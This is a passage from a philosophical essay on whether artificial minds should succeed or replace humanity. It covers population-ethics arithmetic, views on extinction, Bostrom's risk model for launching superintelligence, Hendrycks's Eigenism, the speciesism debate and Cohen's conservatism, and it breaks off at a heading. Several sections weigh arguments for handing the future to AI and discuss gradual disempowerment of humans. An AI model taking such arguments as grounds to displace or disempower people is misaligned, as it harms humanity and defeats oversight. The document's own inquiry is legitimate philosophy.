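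Another weak point is the sacrifice existing people would make. Someone who wants children and grandchildren may not consider giving them up a small sacrifice, however pleasant the artificial company. Shiller himself suggests that sceptics could deny that we can create artificial minds, that we can know we have done so, or that we owe much to future generations. They could also find something irreplaceable in humanity.

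### Dying out and being gone

Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for a very long time.

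We can put numbers on this using A. Suppose that each existing person who dies loses all 50 units of their welfare, and that a trillion people will follow if anyone survives. Killing 99 per cent of the population then destroys 0.495 trillion units. Killing the remaining 1 per cent destroys another 50 trillion, about a hundred times as much. If only existing people count, the first 99 per cent of deaths are 99 times as bad as the rest.

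Parfit was thinking of a war that leaves no successors. If the artificial minds in B took over after everyone died, total welfare would be 500 trillion, about ten times as much as with peace, so the total view ranks this outcome above peace. Someone can accept that ranking and still hold that it is wrong to kill people for the sake of a better future, because ranking outcomes doesn't settle what we may do to bring them about.

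The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in 2025, sorts views about human extinction into three groups using a distinction between going extinct, which is a process, and being extinct, which is the state that follows.

- On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad, for example because people suffer or die early. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered, there would be nothing bad about it.
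- On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad because of what never happens afterwards. The total view belongs here if the future would have been good. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the worst crime imaginable.
- On pro-extinctionist views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, perhaps because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to nature. Most people who hold such views still reject killing, and the philosopher David Benatar accepts extinction only through people ceasing to have children.

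Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Torres still thinks it is extremely important to prevent a catastrophe that would cause extinction, because billions of people would suffer and die. The last people might also suffer in a way that survivors of other disasters don't, since nobody could comfort them with the thought that life would go on.

On an equivalence view, good successors can't compensate for a violent extinction, and a peaceful one is acceptable even without them. On a further-loss view, happy successors could replace lost welfare, but not something that only humans have. Someone who wants humans to die out because life contains too much suffering has little reason to welcome successors who suffer too.

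People who agree that we should avoid "human extinction" can also mean different things by it. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, which would include artificial minds. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants of comparable moral status, even if they aren't biological. By these definitions, artificial successors could kill every member of *Homo sapiens* without causing human extinction, although the killing would still be a terrible crime.

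### Whose objections count?

Some philosophers ask whether causing extinction would wrong anyone, instead of adding up welfare. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns does this in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two can count for a contractualist, because they are harms to existing people. People who never exist cannot object, and the end of civilisation does not in itself give anyone grounds to object. On this view, replacement would not be wrong if it harmed nobody, but it could be wrong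 if it drove the last generations to despair.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that people who might exist could have claims to exist, so causing extinction could be wrong partly because it would deny those claims. This argument would be of limited help to defenders of humanity, because possible artificial minds could have such claims too, and B has a hundred times as many potential successors as A.

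Contractualists usually compare objections individually instead of adding them up, which changes the result. If we choose A, each artificial mind from B misses out on a life worth 5. If we choose B, each existing person loses 20, and each future person from A misses out on a life worth 50. The strongest individual objections are therefore to B, however many artificial minds there would be. But in D each artificial mind would gain 80, so a contractualist who accepted that possible beings can have a claim to exist might have to choose D over A.

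### How much risk would suit people alive today?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) shows that concern for existing people can favour taking great risks with artificial successors, as well as being cautious about them. He compares superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without some breakthrough in medicine.

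His simplest model assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence would give people only 20 extra years, the limit falls to about 33 per cent.

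Waiting could make the launch safer, but people die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch by Bostrom's formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still about 19 per cent. If the risk halves each year instead, the best wait is about four years. If it falls by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, launching immediately is best, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the gain in safety. Bostrom often finds that the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

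In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse. Because it comes from an average, the same calculation would favour a launch that was certain to kill 97 in every hundred people, provided the other three lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's more elaborate models give more cautious results because, in them, extra years can matter less to someone who already has many. He also says his results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

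The result depends on whose interests the model includes. The model leaves out future generations and digital minds that might have moral status, so extinction counts the same whether or not happy successors follow. On the total view, each percentage point of extinction risk in A reduces expected welfare by 0.505 trillion units, slightly more than the combined welfare of everyone now alive. Long delays could therefore be worthwhile if they made extinction even slightly less likely. But if the AIs that killed everyone went on to have enough good lives, the total view might not favour any delay.

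### Making copies count for less

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a theory that is meant to block both the Repugnant Conclusion and the replacement of humanity. It judges an outcome by the sum

S = Σ c × w

where w is an individual's wellbeing and c, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how closely that individual is connected to whoever is judging. An egoist gives c a value of 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks prefers something in between. He treats a person's identity as a pattern of memories, values and relationships, and measures connectedness by how much of that pattern someone else carries. Individuals who carry the same piece of the pattern share the credit for it. If three computers store the same memory, each gets a third of the credit.

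A community has a pattern too, which includes its laws, history and relationships. Suppose that ten billion people with wellbeing of 30 carry the whole pattern of their community, so its score is 30. A fifth of the pattern is generic, such as common language and general knowledge. Now add 100 trillion artificial minds that have wellbeing of 5 and share only this generic fifth. There are so many of them that they take almost all the credit for it, and the score falls to

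0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25

Adding more such minds can't raise the score again. If the humans then died out and the rest of their pattern was lost, it would fall to 1. Hendrycks concludes that sharing credit in this way "prevents replacement".

That claim is too strong for minds that share anything with us. If the artificial minds had wellbeing above 150, the generic fifth alone would be worth more than the original 30, so replacement would raise the score. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries might reach such levels. Only minds with no connection to the community would count for nothing, however happy they were.

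The formula also leads to a version of the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose a billion tormented minds at −50 joined the community instead of the 100 trillion minds at 5. They would get only an eleventh of the credit for the generic fifth, and the score would be about 28.5. By this measure, adding a billion lives of torment is better than adding 100 trillion lives worth living.

MacAskill discounts near-duplicates without giving special weight to anyone's own community. He points out that the total, average and critical-level views all imply that, with fixed resources, the best future would consist of copies of whichever mind produced welfare most efficiently. He thinks a world of varied, excellent lives would be better than one in which everyone lives the same excellent life. On his "saturation view", an experience therefore adds less to the world's value when many like it already exist.

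In a simple version, each further copy of a life might add 90 per cent as much value as the one before. Any number of copies of a life worth 5 would be worth at most 50 in total. MacAskill's own version discounts noticeably only when there are very many similar experiences. The discount also applies to suffering, so another instance of torture adds less badness if many similar ones have already happened, although it is just as bad for the victim. He admits that the view's implications for some very bad worlds are hard to accept.

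The saturation view gives no reason to prefer humans to artificial minds that are equally happy and equally varied. Hendrycks's theory does, but the preference depends on who is judging. Hendrycks hopes that AIs will develop long shared histories with particular people and so come to see protecting those people as protecting part of themselves. A community of artificial minds without such ties could use the same formula and give humans almost no weight.

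## Whether favouring humanity is a prejudice

Hendrycks's formula lets a human give extra weight to humans and an artificial mind give extra weight to its own kind. Most people accept something similar about families. Parents have a special reason to look after their own children, and they don't have to think those children are better than anyone else's. Perhaps humans are likewise allowed to prefer a human future, even if successors would have lives as good as ours or better.

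Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative, meaning that they refer back to the person who has them. You can state an agent-neutral reason without mentioning that person. Derek Parfit introduced the terms in 1984 for a distinction that Thomas Nagel had drawn in 1970, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Suppose a woman has a reason to phone a friend because it would make the friend happy. Her reason is agent-neutral if it is simply that the call would make someone happy, but agent-relative if it is that the call would make *her* friend happy.

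If human lives were worth more than artificial lives, that would be an agent-neutral reason to prefer humans, and artificial minds would have to accept it too. "They are our own kind" is an agent-relative reason, which artificial minds could also give for preferring themselves. Someone who prefers humans for this second reason could still choose the previous section's future A, with a trillion more humans at a welfare of 50, while admitting that future D, with a trillion artificial minds at 80, is impartially better.

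### Singer's comparison with racism

The philosopher Peter Singer considers favouring humanity a prejudice. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, he recalls arguing in *Animal Liberation* that people discount animals' interests merely because animals aren't human, and that this bias resembles racism and sexism in important respects. He holds that equal interests should count equally, whoever has them. That doesn't mean treating everyone the same, since a dog has no interest in voting. But if a dog and a child feel equally bad pain, the child's pain isn't worse just because the child is human.

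Singer thinks that killing a human is usually more serious than killing an animal, because most humans are self-aware, rational and able to make their own choices. He calls beings with these features "persons", and he would check for the features in each individual. An artificial mind could be a person in this sense. If it wanted to go on living as much as a human did, Singer's principle would give the two wishes equal weight. Hanson accuses people of much the same bias when he complains that they "other" artificial minds.

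Hopster (2019) notes in *The Speciesism Debate* that not all ethicists accept the comparison between speciesism and racism. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu, who accepts it, called the philosopher Bernard Williams's *The Human Prejudice* the most sophisticated defence of the opposing view.

### Williams on who is judging

Williams thinks there is no cosmic scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. Several views assume that there is one. Renaissance admirers of humanity thought humans had great importance in the universe because they were splendid. Martin Luther thought humans were wretched, but that their wretchedness was of the greatest importance. People who feel insignificant when they look at the size of the galaxy also assume a cosmic scale, and think humans score very low on it.

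People who favour humans therefore needn't claim that humans are superior. They may only mean that humans are "more important to us", which Williams finds unsurprising.

A critic can still ask for a reason, because "she's one of us" is also what a racist might say. Williams answers that racists and sexists have seldom relied on race or sex alone. When pressed to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, and these false claims helped to sustain racism and sexism. In contrast, people treat "it's a human being" as a reason in itself. If they hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without asking what those human beings are like. Williams concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

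He then asks Singer why self-awareness and rationality should matter. If they matter because we value them, being human matters for the same reason, since we value that too. If they matter because a universe containing them is simply better, Singer is relying on the cosmic scale after all. But Singer has another answer, which is that a dog in pain wants the pain to stop, whether or not this matters from a human or cosmic point of view. Animals have their own points of view, and conscious successors would too, so we aren't limited to choosing between a human point of view and a cosmic one.

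Williams also attacks a common picture of impartiality, in which an ideal observer takes on all the world's suffering equally. He thinks this would be an unendurable nightmare even for a few seconds, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that the observer would take on happiness as well, and would want to destroy the world only if suffering outweighed it. Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) defends Williams by arguing that any observer who resembled a sane, decent person would be too tormented for the happiness to be much consolation. That may be true, but impartial judgement doesn't require such feelings. A doctor can count each patient's pain equally when she decides whom to treat first, without feeling all of it herself, which would leave her unable to work.

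### The benevolent aliens

Williams says the only question about animals is how we should treat them, because they can't ask us to justify ourselves. But if intelligent aliens arrived, he says, anyone who thought this was the only question about them would be seriously underestimating the problem. The same would be true of artificial minds that could argue with us.

Williams imagines aliens who are kind, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our peculiarities. Some humans want to collaborate and others to resist. Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity against assimilation. He argues that loyalty to one's species, like loyalty to one's people, is an ethical idea. We rarely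 have to spell it out, he says, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

Williams finally supposes that the aliens study our history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve while humans are in it. People who accept only moral principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If they hesitated, Williams doesn't see how they could be sure their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks "Which side are you on?" would be the only question left.

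Grau quotes Singer's reply, "I'm on the side that does what is right". Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find that only removing humanity could prevent much greater misery. But if that were so, he would reject the tribal instinct to defend our species. His position is consistent, but it won't persuade resisters who think loyalty to humanity is part of what is right. Williams's question can't persuade the other side either, since someone can understand it and still choose the aliens.

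Savulescu says that people could resist out of self-interest even if morality favoured the aliens, much as a soldier might have most reason to desert. Grau objects that this doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally right. Self-interest would also give people little reason to resist slow replacement, since hardly anyone alive today would lose anything if humanity dwindled over three hundred years. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line".

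### Would the same reasoning excuse racial loyalty?

Williams's reasoning looks worse if we replace "human" with "white". A racist could agree that the universe has no favourites, claim no superiority for white people, and say only that they are more important to him. Savulescu points out that racists could have treated race as a basic reason that needs no justification. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, so he doesn't need to show that they couldn't have worked otherwise. That is a fair reading of Williams, but a racist who gives no reasons is no better than one who gives bad reasons. Whether a preference comes with a justification therefore can't be what makes racism wrong and loyalty to humanity acceptable.

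Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half the people we know are made of silicon. We probably wouldn't mind much, which he takes to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that "human" in moral life is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that we would still call our silicon neighbours human. If he is right, loyalty to humanity might extend to uploaded minds that lived among us as our friends and relatives, in which case it would give us no reason to object to a future populated by them.

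In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) offer a more promising way to separate the two loyalties. They argue that partiality needs an attachment that has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. Suppose you can save either two strangers drowning on one side of a pier or one person drowning on the other. You may be justified in saving the one if he is your brother, but not if he merely belongs to your race. Pugh and colleagues consider an explanation from the philosopher John Cottingham, who thinks a partiality is justified if it has a place in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Racial partiality fails this test because people have done better without it. Pugh and colleagues object that racism would then be acceptable wherever it helped people flourish. They suggest that one could instead look for relationships that have final value.

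Humans might have such a relationship because they developed language, reasoning and their other distinctive capacities over a shared biological and cultural history. Chimpanzees share only the earlier part of it. But members of a race can share a history too, and the descendants of slaves may have good reason to value theirs. Shared history may explain why a loyalty is worth having without showing what that loyalty permits. Artificial minds might also share part of this history if they grow up within human culture and help to continue it.

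Whether the preference is a prejudice also depends on whom it harms. A government that wanted the future to be white would insult and threaten people of other races who are alive now. If humans preferred a human future before any artificial persons existed, there would be none to insult. Once they did exist, treating them as inferiors could be as bad as racism, whatever history humans share with each other. Not creating successors is therefore easier to defend than mistreating them.

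### How much extra weight?

Pugh and colleagues use two imagined fires to test whether we may favour humans. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial who is a person, and they think you should save the extraterrestrial. In the second, both are persons, and they find it plausible that you may save the human. Being human could therefore break a tie, but not outweigh the difference between a person and a non-person. They report that the philosopher Jeff McMahan doubts species membership gives us any reason for partiality, and thinks it could at most justify doing "marginally more" for humans.

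A slight preference for humans wouldn't reverse the total view's rankings in the previous section. Someone who added up welfare would have to count each unit of human welfare about 1.6 times as much as a unit of artificial welfare to rank A above D, and about ten times as much to rank A above B, which has 100 trillion artificial minds at 5. But these figures depend on the assumption that failing to create a happy mind is a loss. If we owe nothing to minds that never exist, even a slight preference could be enough reason to choose a human future.

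### The invading fleet

*Should The Future Be Human?* avoids partiality by appealing to rights. Alexander bets that even Larry Page, the Google co-founder who reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism, would side with humanity against the murderous aliens described earlier. He also thinks it would be very strange to call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The objection to such a massacre doesn't depend on being Native American, since an English observer could make it too.

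Rights to life, liberty and property would also protect peaceful artificial minds from humans. Williams, by contrast, thinks that if aliens came to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that when a tiger attacked him, he defended himself and not his right. Stirner's attitude explains why the victim fights back, but unlike an appeal to rights, it gives a third party no reason to help him instead of the tiger.

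But these rights don't guarantee humans a lasting place in the world. *Alignment and succession* says you and your lineage should be allowed to keep living and holding power even if someone "proved" that something else was "more optimal". A commenter replied that the gradual disempowerment described earlier could happen without anyone violating people's property rights. Alexander's rights also wouldn't prevent people from freely choosing not to have children. He says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't want to replace us by force.

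### Panickssery's preference for her own kind

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery openly defends partiality in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of moral value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says biology has hardwired in her. She wouldn't sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she thinks supporters of replacement deny this preference altogether.

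Most people wouldn't sterilise or kill strangers for that purpose either, so her example is persuasive partly because it involves violating rights. A better test would be a couple who could either have a child or pay for strangers to have a slightly happier one. Few people would blame them for either choice, which supports a permission to continue one's own line, but not a duty to do so.

Panickssery accepts very gradual change if each generation comes from the last and endorses the next. Humans evolved from apes this way, and at no point did one group replace the other. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. She might even accept descendants who evolved extremely fast from uploads of her family, provided the simulation was accurate and everyone in between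 had a full life. She values children for themselves, not as steps towards grandchildren. Her preference concerns ancestry and continuity more than having a biological body, and she allows that a worthy AI successor would be worth building if human extinction were almost inevitable.

One commenter objected that he had a hardwired preference too, for hurting people who opposed him, which he worked hard to suppress. Another replied that we can reject impulses that undermine our other aims and keep those that don't. The first answered that a preference for humans could also get in the way of other aims, such as more joy and a greater variety of minds. The first commenter is right that biology can't justify a preference, just as it couldn't justify fitness as a standard of value. The preference should be judged by whether people still hold it after thinking about where it came from and what they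 give up for it. Some may find that their affection extends further than they expected, as it does when parents adopt.

In the comments, Panickssery says it would be strange to ask other people to prefer her family to their own, but she expects most people to share her preference for the human species. Her argument has little force against someone who doesn't share that preference and would be delighted to leave the world to artificial minds.

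### What each argument permits

The table applies each argument to three situations. Some verdicts are inferences, because not all these writers discuss all three.

| Argument | Resisting a violent takeover | Refusing to create successors | Condemning a peaceful, voluntary handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer's impartiality | Yes, unless the takeover would prevent much greater misery | Depends on whether failing to create happy minds is a loss | Only if the outcome would be worse |
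| Williams's loyalty to humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes, as disloyal |
| Partiality based on shared history | Yes, though the victims' rights matter more | Yes, if possible minds have no claim to exist | Weakly at most |
| Alexander's rights | Yes | Yes, if nobody has a right to be created | No |
| Panickssery's preference | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only to people who share it |

All five allow people to resist a violent takeover in ordinary circumstances, so people can oppose one without first settling whether speciesism is a prejudice. They differ most on a handover that everyone wants, but few real handovers would be unanimous. If 90 per cent of people chose to have no children and leave the world to artificial minds, the other 10 per cent would keep their rights to life, liberty and property. Anyone who sterilised them to complete the handover would be doing what the llamas did to the chimpanzees.

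## Whether humanity would be an irreplaceable loss

An alien traveller with no loyalty to humanity might still be sorry to hear that humans had died out, even if happier minds had replaced them. Partiality towards humans can't explain this regret. The philosopher G. A. Cohen suggested another explanation in a paper about conservatism, by which he meant an attitude towards valuable things, not a political programme.

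*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what already has value, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one. Anyone who cares only about how much beauty the world contains should welcome the exchange. Cohen thinks that this view treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty, and that the statue itself is worth keeping.

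Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing something apart from how much value it contains. People can value it as the particular valuable thing it is (particular value), as an art lover values the statue, or because of its relation to them (personal value), as a widow might value her husband's worn-out watch. Strangers can share the art lover's reason but not the widow's. If humanity has only personal value, Cohen's argument adds little to Panickssery's preference for her own kind. If it has particular value, the alien traveller and even the successors would have a reason to regret losing it.

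The statue has no obvious counterpart in gradual replacement. Everyone now alive will probably die whether or not successors arrive, and if people slowly stopped having children, no particular person would be destroyed to make room. An objection to gradual replacement must therefore be based on something that outlasts individuals, such as a language, a tradition or humanity as a whole. Mogensen notes that some philosophers regard humanity itself as something to conserve in Cohen's sense.

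An ordinary weighing of outcomes might also account for such a loss. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge acts by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of final value. A more beautiful new statue would still lack the old one's five hundred years in the square. Similarly, no designer could give successors the history of having built the pyramids.

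### How much better would successors have to be?

Cohen didn't say how large an improvement would justify destroying something valuable. In an early version of the paper, he told readers not to expect an answer. Harry (2007) quotes that passage in *The Truth in Conservatism* and partly disputes it.

In the discussion of population ethics, total welfare is 50.5 trillion in future A, where humans continue, and 80.5 trillion in future D, where artificial minds take their place. If losing humanity subtracts a single fixed amount from the value of D, that amount must exceed 30 trillion units for A to be better. This is sixty times the combined welfare of everyone alive at the start of A. If D had ten times as many artificial minds, the amount would have to exceed about 750 trillion. On the total view, a large enough population of successors would outweigh any fixed loss.

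The loss from replacement could instead grow with what is at stake. Someone might accept replacement only if the successors' future were at least a quarter better than the human one. They would then accept D, which is 59 per cent better than A. Refusing D would require a stronger bias than the statue example supports, since the new statue was only somewhat better than the old one.

But successors may not need everything that humans have. Under Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, humans would keep 0.01 per cent of all resources. Setting that share aside is worthwhile if losing humanity would be worse than losing one ten-thousandth of the future's value. Even a weak version of Cohen's principle is therefore a good reason to preserve humanity, though it gives little reason to deny successors the rest.

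### A preference that depends on the starting point

A preference for things as they are can look like mere habit. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) discusses a test for this proposed by Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence needs to explain why the present level is the best one. Otherwise, we should suspect that they prefer it only because they are used to it.

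One explanation, based on Cohen's principle, is that raising or lowering intelligence might damage existing ways of life that are worth keeping, even if better ones are possible. But the principle doesn't justify every attachment to the present. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British drivers to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to refuse, since driving on the left isn't valuable for its own sake. Nebel also thinks that ending injustice usually matters more than saving the valuable things bound up with it, as the pyramids of ancient Egypt were with slavery.

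A conservative's preferences depend on the starting point. While humans exist, she prefers them to slightly better successors, but if the successors existed instead, she would prefer the successors. Nebel borrows a model of such preferences from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. On this model, she prefers only one of the two from any given starting point, so she doesn't contradict herself. A series of exchanges also can't bring her back to where she began, provided she accepts only exchanges that increase value.

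She can still get stuck if a large improvement requires smaller ones first. Suppose the human future is worth 100, a first kind of successor would bring a future worth 120, and a second kind one worth 144. If she insists on an improvement of at least a quarter, she would refuse to exchange humans for the first kind, which is only 20 per cent better, but would accept the second, which is 44 per cent better. Now suppose only the first kind can build the second. Humans might agree to both steps as a single plan. But if the first successors are as conservative as the humans were, they will refuse to give way to the second kind, which is only 20 per cent better than they are. The plan would then stop at 120, which the humans would have rejected.

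Nebel tentatively defends using the present as a baseline for comparison. He draws on the philosopher Larry Temkin, who doubts that "better than" is always transitive. If Temkin is right, every option might be worse than some other option, and people would need a baseline to choose at all. A hiring committee, for example, could compare each applicant with leaving the post empty and appoint whoever would be the greatest improvement. Similarly, the humans could rank both kinds of successor by comparing each with themselves. Their plan would still fail, because the first successors would use their own existence as the baseline.

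### Why keep a valuable thing?

Even if a statue is worth caring about for itself, that may not mean we should refuse a substitute. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines someone who loses a dress that belonged to Princess Diana but acquires another of her dresses. The lost dress was more than a means to something else, but it isn't clear that the owner has much to regret. Nebel also thinks that nobody has a reason to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available.

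His example of All Souls College, Oxford, raises a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to protect humanity this way. Suppose the college becomes a Christian rock label and we can still reverse the change. A conservative should surely want the old college back. But under Cohen's principle, we should preserve whatever valuable thing exists now, which is the label. Similarly, the principle would protect humanity only until worthwhile successors took over. After that, it would give them a reason to preserve themselves but none to bring humans back.

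Nebel attributes a different version to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, on which we have reason to preserve valuable things that we actually value, because valuing something involves becoming attached to it. We can't be attached to successors who don't exist yet, which explains the bias towards humanity. Quigley (2024) gives a related explanation in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, which is that severing an attachment hurts. But only someone who still exists can feel that pain. If attachment were all that mattered, people could reduce the loss by changing slowly or by coming to love their successors.

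Nebel proposes that we have reason to preserve a thing, whether or not anyone is attached to it, if it is worth caring about for its own sake and if continuing to exist is good for it. Successors who never exist are not worse off, so this gives us no reason to create them. The proposal applies to humanity only if things can go well or badly for humanity as a whole, not just for individual humans. Nebel is inclined to say that things can go well or badly for ecosystems, sculptures and friendships. Anyone who finds it strange to say that a sculpture can be harmed will probably doubt that a species can be.

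### Frick on the value of humanity

In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) asks why we should want humanity to survive. He develops the answer that humanity has final value and that the right response is to sustain it, just as someone who cherishes the Great Sphinx wants it to last but needn't want more sphinxes. Another answer is that we should maximise the number of happy lives, but this would make it just as good for trillions of people to live all at once, followed by nobody, as for the same number to live over millions of years.

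Finneron-Burns points out in *‘Humanity’* that humanity can't last the way a statue does, because humans die. If we could respect the value of humans without creating more of them, we could respect it and still let humans die out. She suggests comparing humanity to a forest. Someone who wants a forest to survive doesn't have to plant other forests, but does have to replace the trees.

The comparison leaves open whether the new trees must be the same species. Frick says that what makes humanity special is its capacities for language, reason, morality, art and science, and its sense of history. Non-human successors might have all of these. He also imagines humans who live in separate generations, each unaware that the others ever existed. He says the species would survive, but much of what we mean by "humanity" would not. So he doesn't think biology is enough, but he doesn't say what the survival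 of humanity does require.

Humanity's capacities may matter in the way a statue's beauty does. Beauty gives people a reason to keep the statue, but another beautiful statue doesn't bring back a destroyed one. By this reasoning, successors with those capacities would have final value of their own, but humanity would still be gone unless the successors counted as its continuation.

Other writers think that only the capacities matter. Ord says that if people created new kinds of moral agents, his term "humanity" should include them. In a passage quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, he writes that he loves humanity "not because we are Homo sapiens, but because of our capacity to flourish".

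Finneron-Burns tests this view by imagining a virus that leaves people alive but destroys their ability to reason. If we think humanity has ended in this case, we must care about more than the survival of human bodies. She still includes bodies in her definition of humanity, alongside reason, culture and flourishing. She appeals to Williams's idea that it can matter to us that members of our own species are the ones who reason, have a culture and flourish. She concludes that intelligent life continuing without humans would be no better than human extinction.

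That conclusion is too strong, because someone loyal to humans could still prefer a universe with music in it to an empty one. A definition of when humanity has ended doesn't establish how bad that would be.

### Scheffler on those who come after

Scheffler's best-known argument concerns the lives of people alive now. He asks readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects many of their activities would come to seem pointless. A researcher might see no reason to keep looking for a cancer treatment that would take decades to find. He also considers a world in which everyone has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody in that world dies early, but he expects people would still lose heart.

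In *Death and the Afterlife* (Boston Review), Scheffler says that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. People know they will die, and most still care about their work, friends and causes. He thinks this would be much harder if humanity were about to end.

Scheffler's claim is about the human race, but the same thought experiment works with successors. If everyone were infertile and artificial minds were going to carry on after the last human died, the cancer researcher's work would still lose most of its point, because the new minds wouldn't get cancer. A mathematician, though, could leave them an unfinished proof. A novelist would need readers who understood jealousy and grief, as only some successors might. Successors would therefore preserve the meaning of some human activities better than others.

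This gives people a reason to want heirs of some kind, but the reason concerns the lives of those already here. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial in this way, and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. Some generation of *Homo sapiens* will have to be the last, and good successors might make its position easier to bear by taking over work it could not finish.

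### What would make successors ours

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as the offspring of human minds. He expected them eventually to go their own way, as grown children do, while their biological parents faded out. If the comparison is right, the replacement of humanity by machines would be more like a family continuing than dying out.

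Descent matters less to the comparison than one might expect. Adopted children are their parents' heirs without sharing their genes. Descent is also not enough to make an heir. The mouse-like rodents in the discussion of Hanson would descend from us, but would know nothing of us and continue nothing that we did.

Memory seems more important. Uploaded minds could remember human childhoods, and other successors could learn about them from records. But a paperclip maker might also keep a complete archive of human history because it helped it make predictions. To inherit a past, successors would have to care about it to some extent for its own sake, as people care about their grandparents' stories.

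The same goes for culture. A machine that can produce a perfect sonnet on request has the technique, but a tradition of poetry also needs members who read earlier poems, argue about them and try to do better. Successors could change such a tradition greatly and still belong to it. Similarly, All Souls could admit undergraduates and remain recognisably the same college, but not if it gave up scholarship to sell records.

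Shared projects are another link between humanity and its successors. Finneron-Burns describes the researcher Bruce Tonn's concern for humanity's "unfinished business", meaning what people have made or could still make and improve. Successors who wanted to understand the origin of life, or to finish abolishing cruelty, would continue work that people began. They might also feel grateful for what earlier people did, and gratitude, unlike shared knowledge alone, would give them a reason to look after any remaining humans.

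A successor could have all these links and still be bad, just as a tyrant can be a legitimate heir. The civilisation that Christiano imagined evolving in a simulation would have none of them, because it would have no human past to inherit, but it might still be kind and happy. Whether successors are ours is therefore a separate question from whether they are good, and Moravec's phrase is only about the first.

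Some transhumanists, who want to use technology to move beyond human limits, suggest a looser test. They say the only permanent thing about humans is the need to change, so leaving *Homo sapiens* behind would preserve what is most human about us. This test is far too loose, because a paperclip maker that kept redesigning itself would pass it.

There might also be several equally good heirs. Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, treats the problem mathematically by following a characteristic of a system, such as its honesty, through a series of changes. At each change the characteristic may have no descendant, one or several. Once it has none, it never has one again. Shkrob calls the characteristic preserved if it always has exactly one descendant, and diluted if it sometimes has several but never none.

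Suppose engineers copy an artificial mind raised in a human family and send one copy to Mars and one to Venus. If swapping the copies would leave the whole structure unchanged, a rule based only on structure could count both as humanity's heirs, or neither, but not just one. Choosing one would require information from outside the structure, much as a will can name one of two identical twins. Part of that information might be whom people had accepted as their heirs, and people can accept heirs only while they are still around.

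### What we owe the dead

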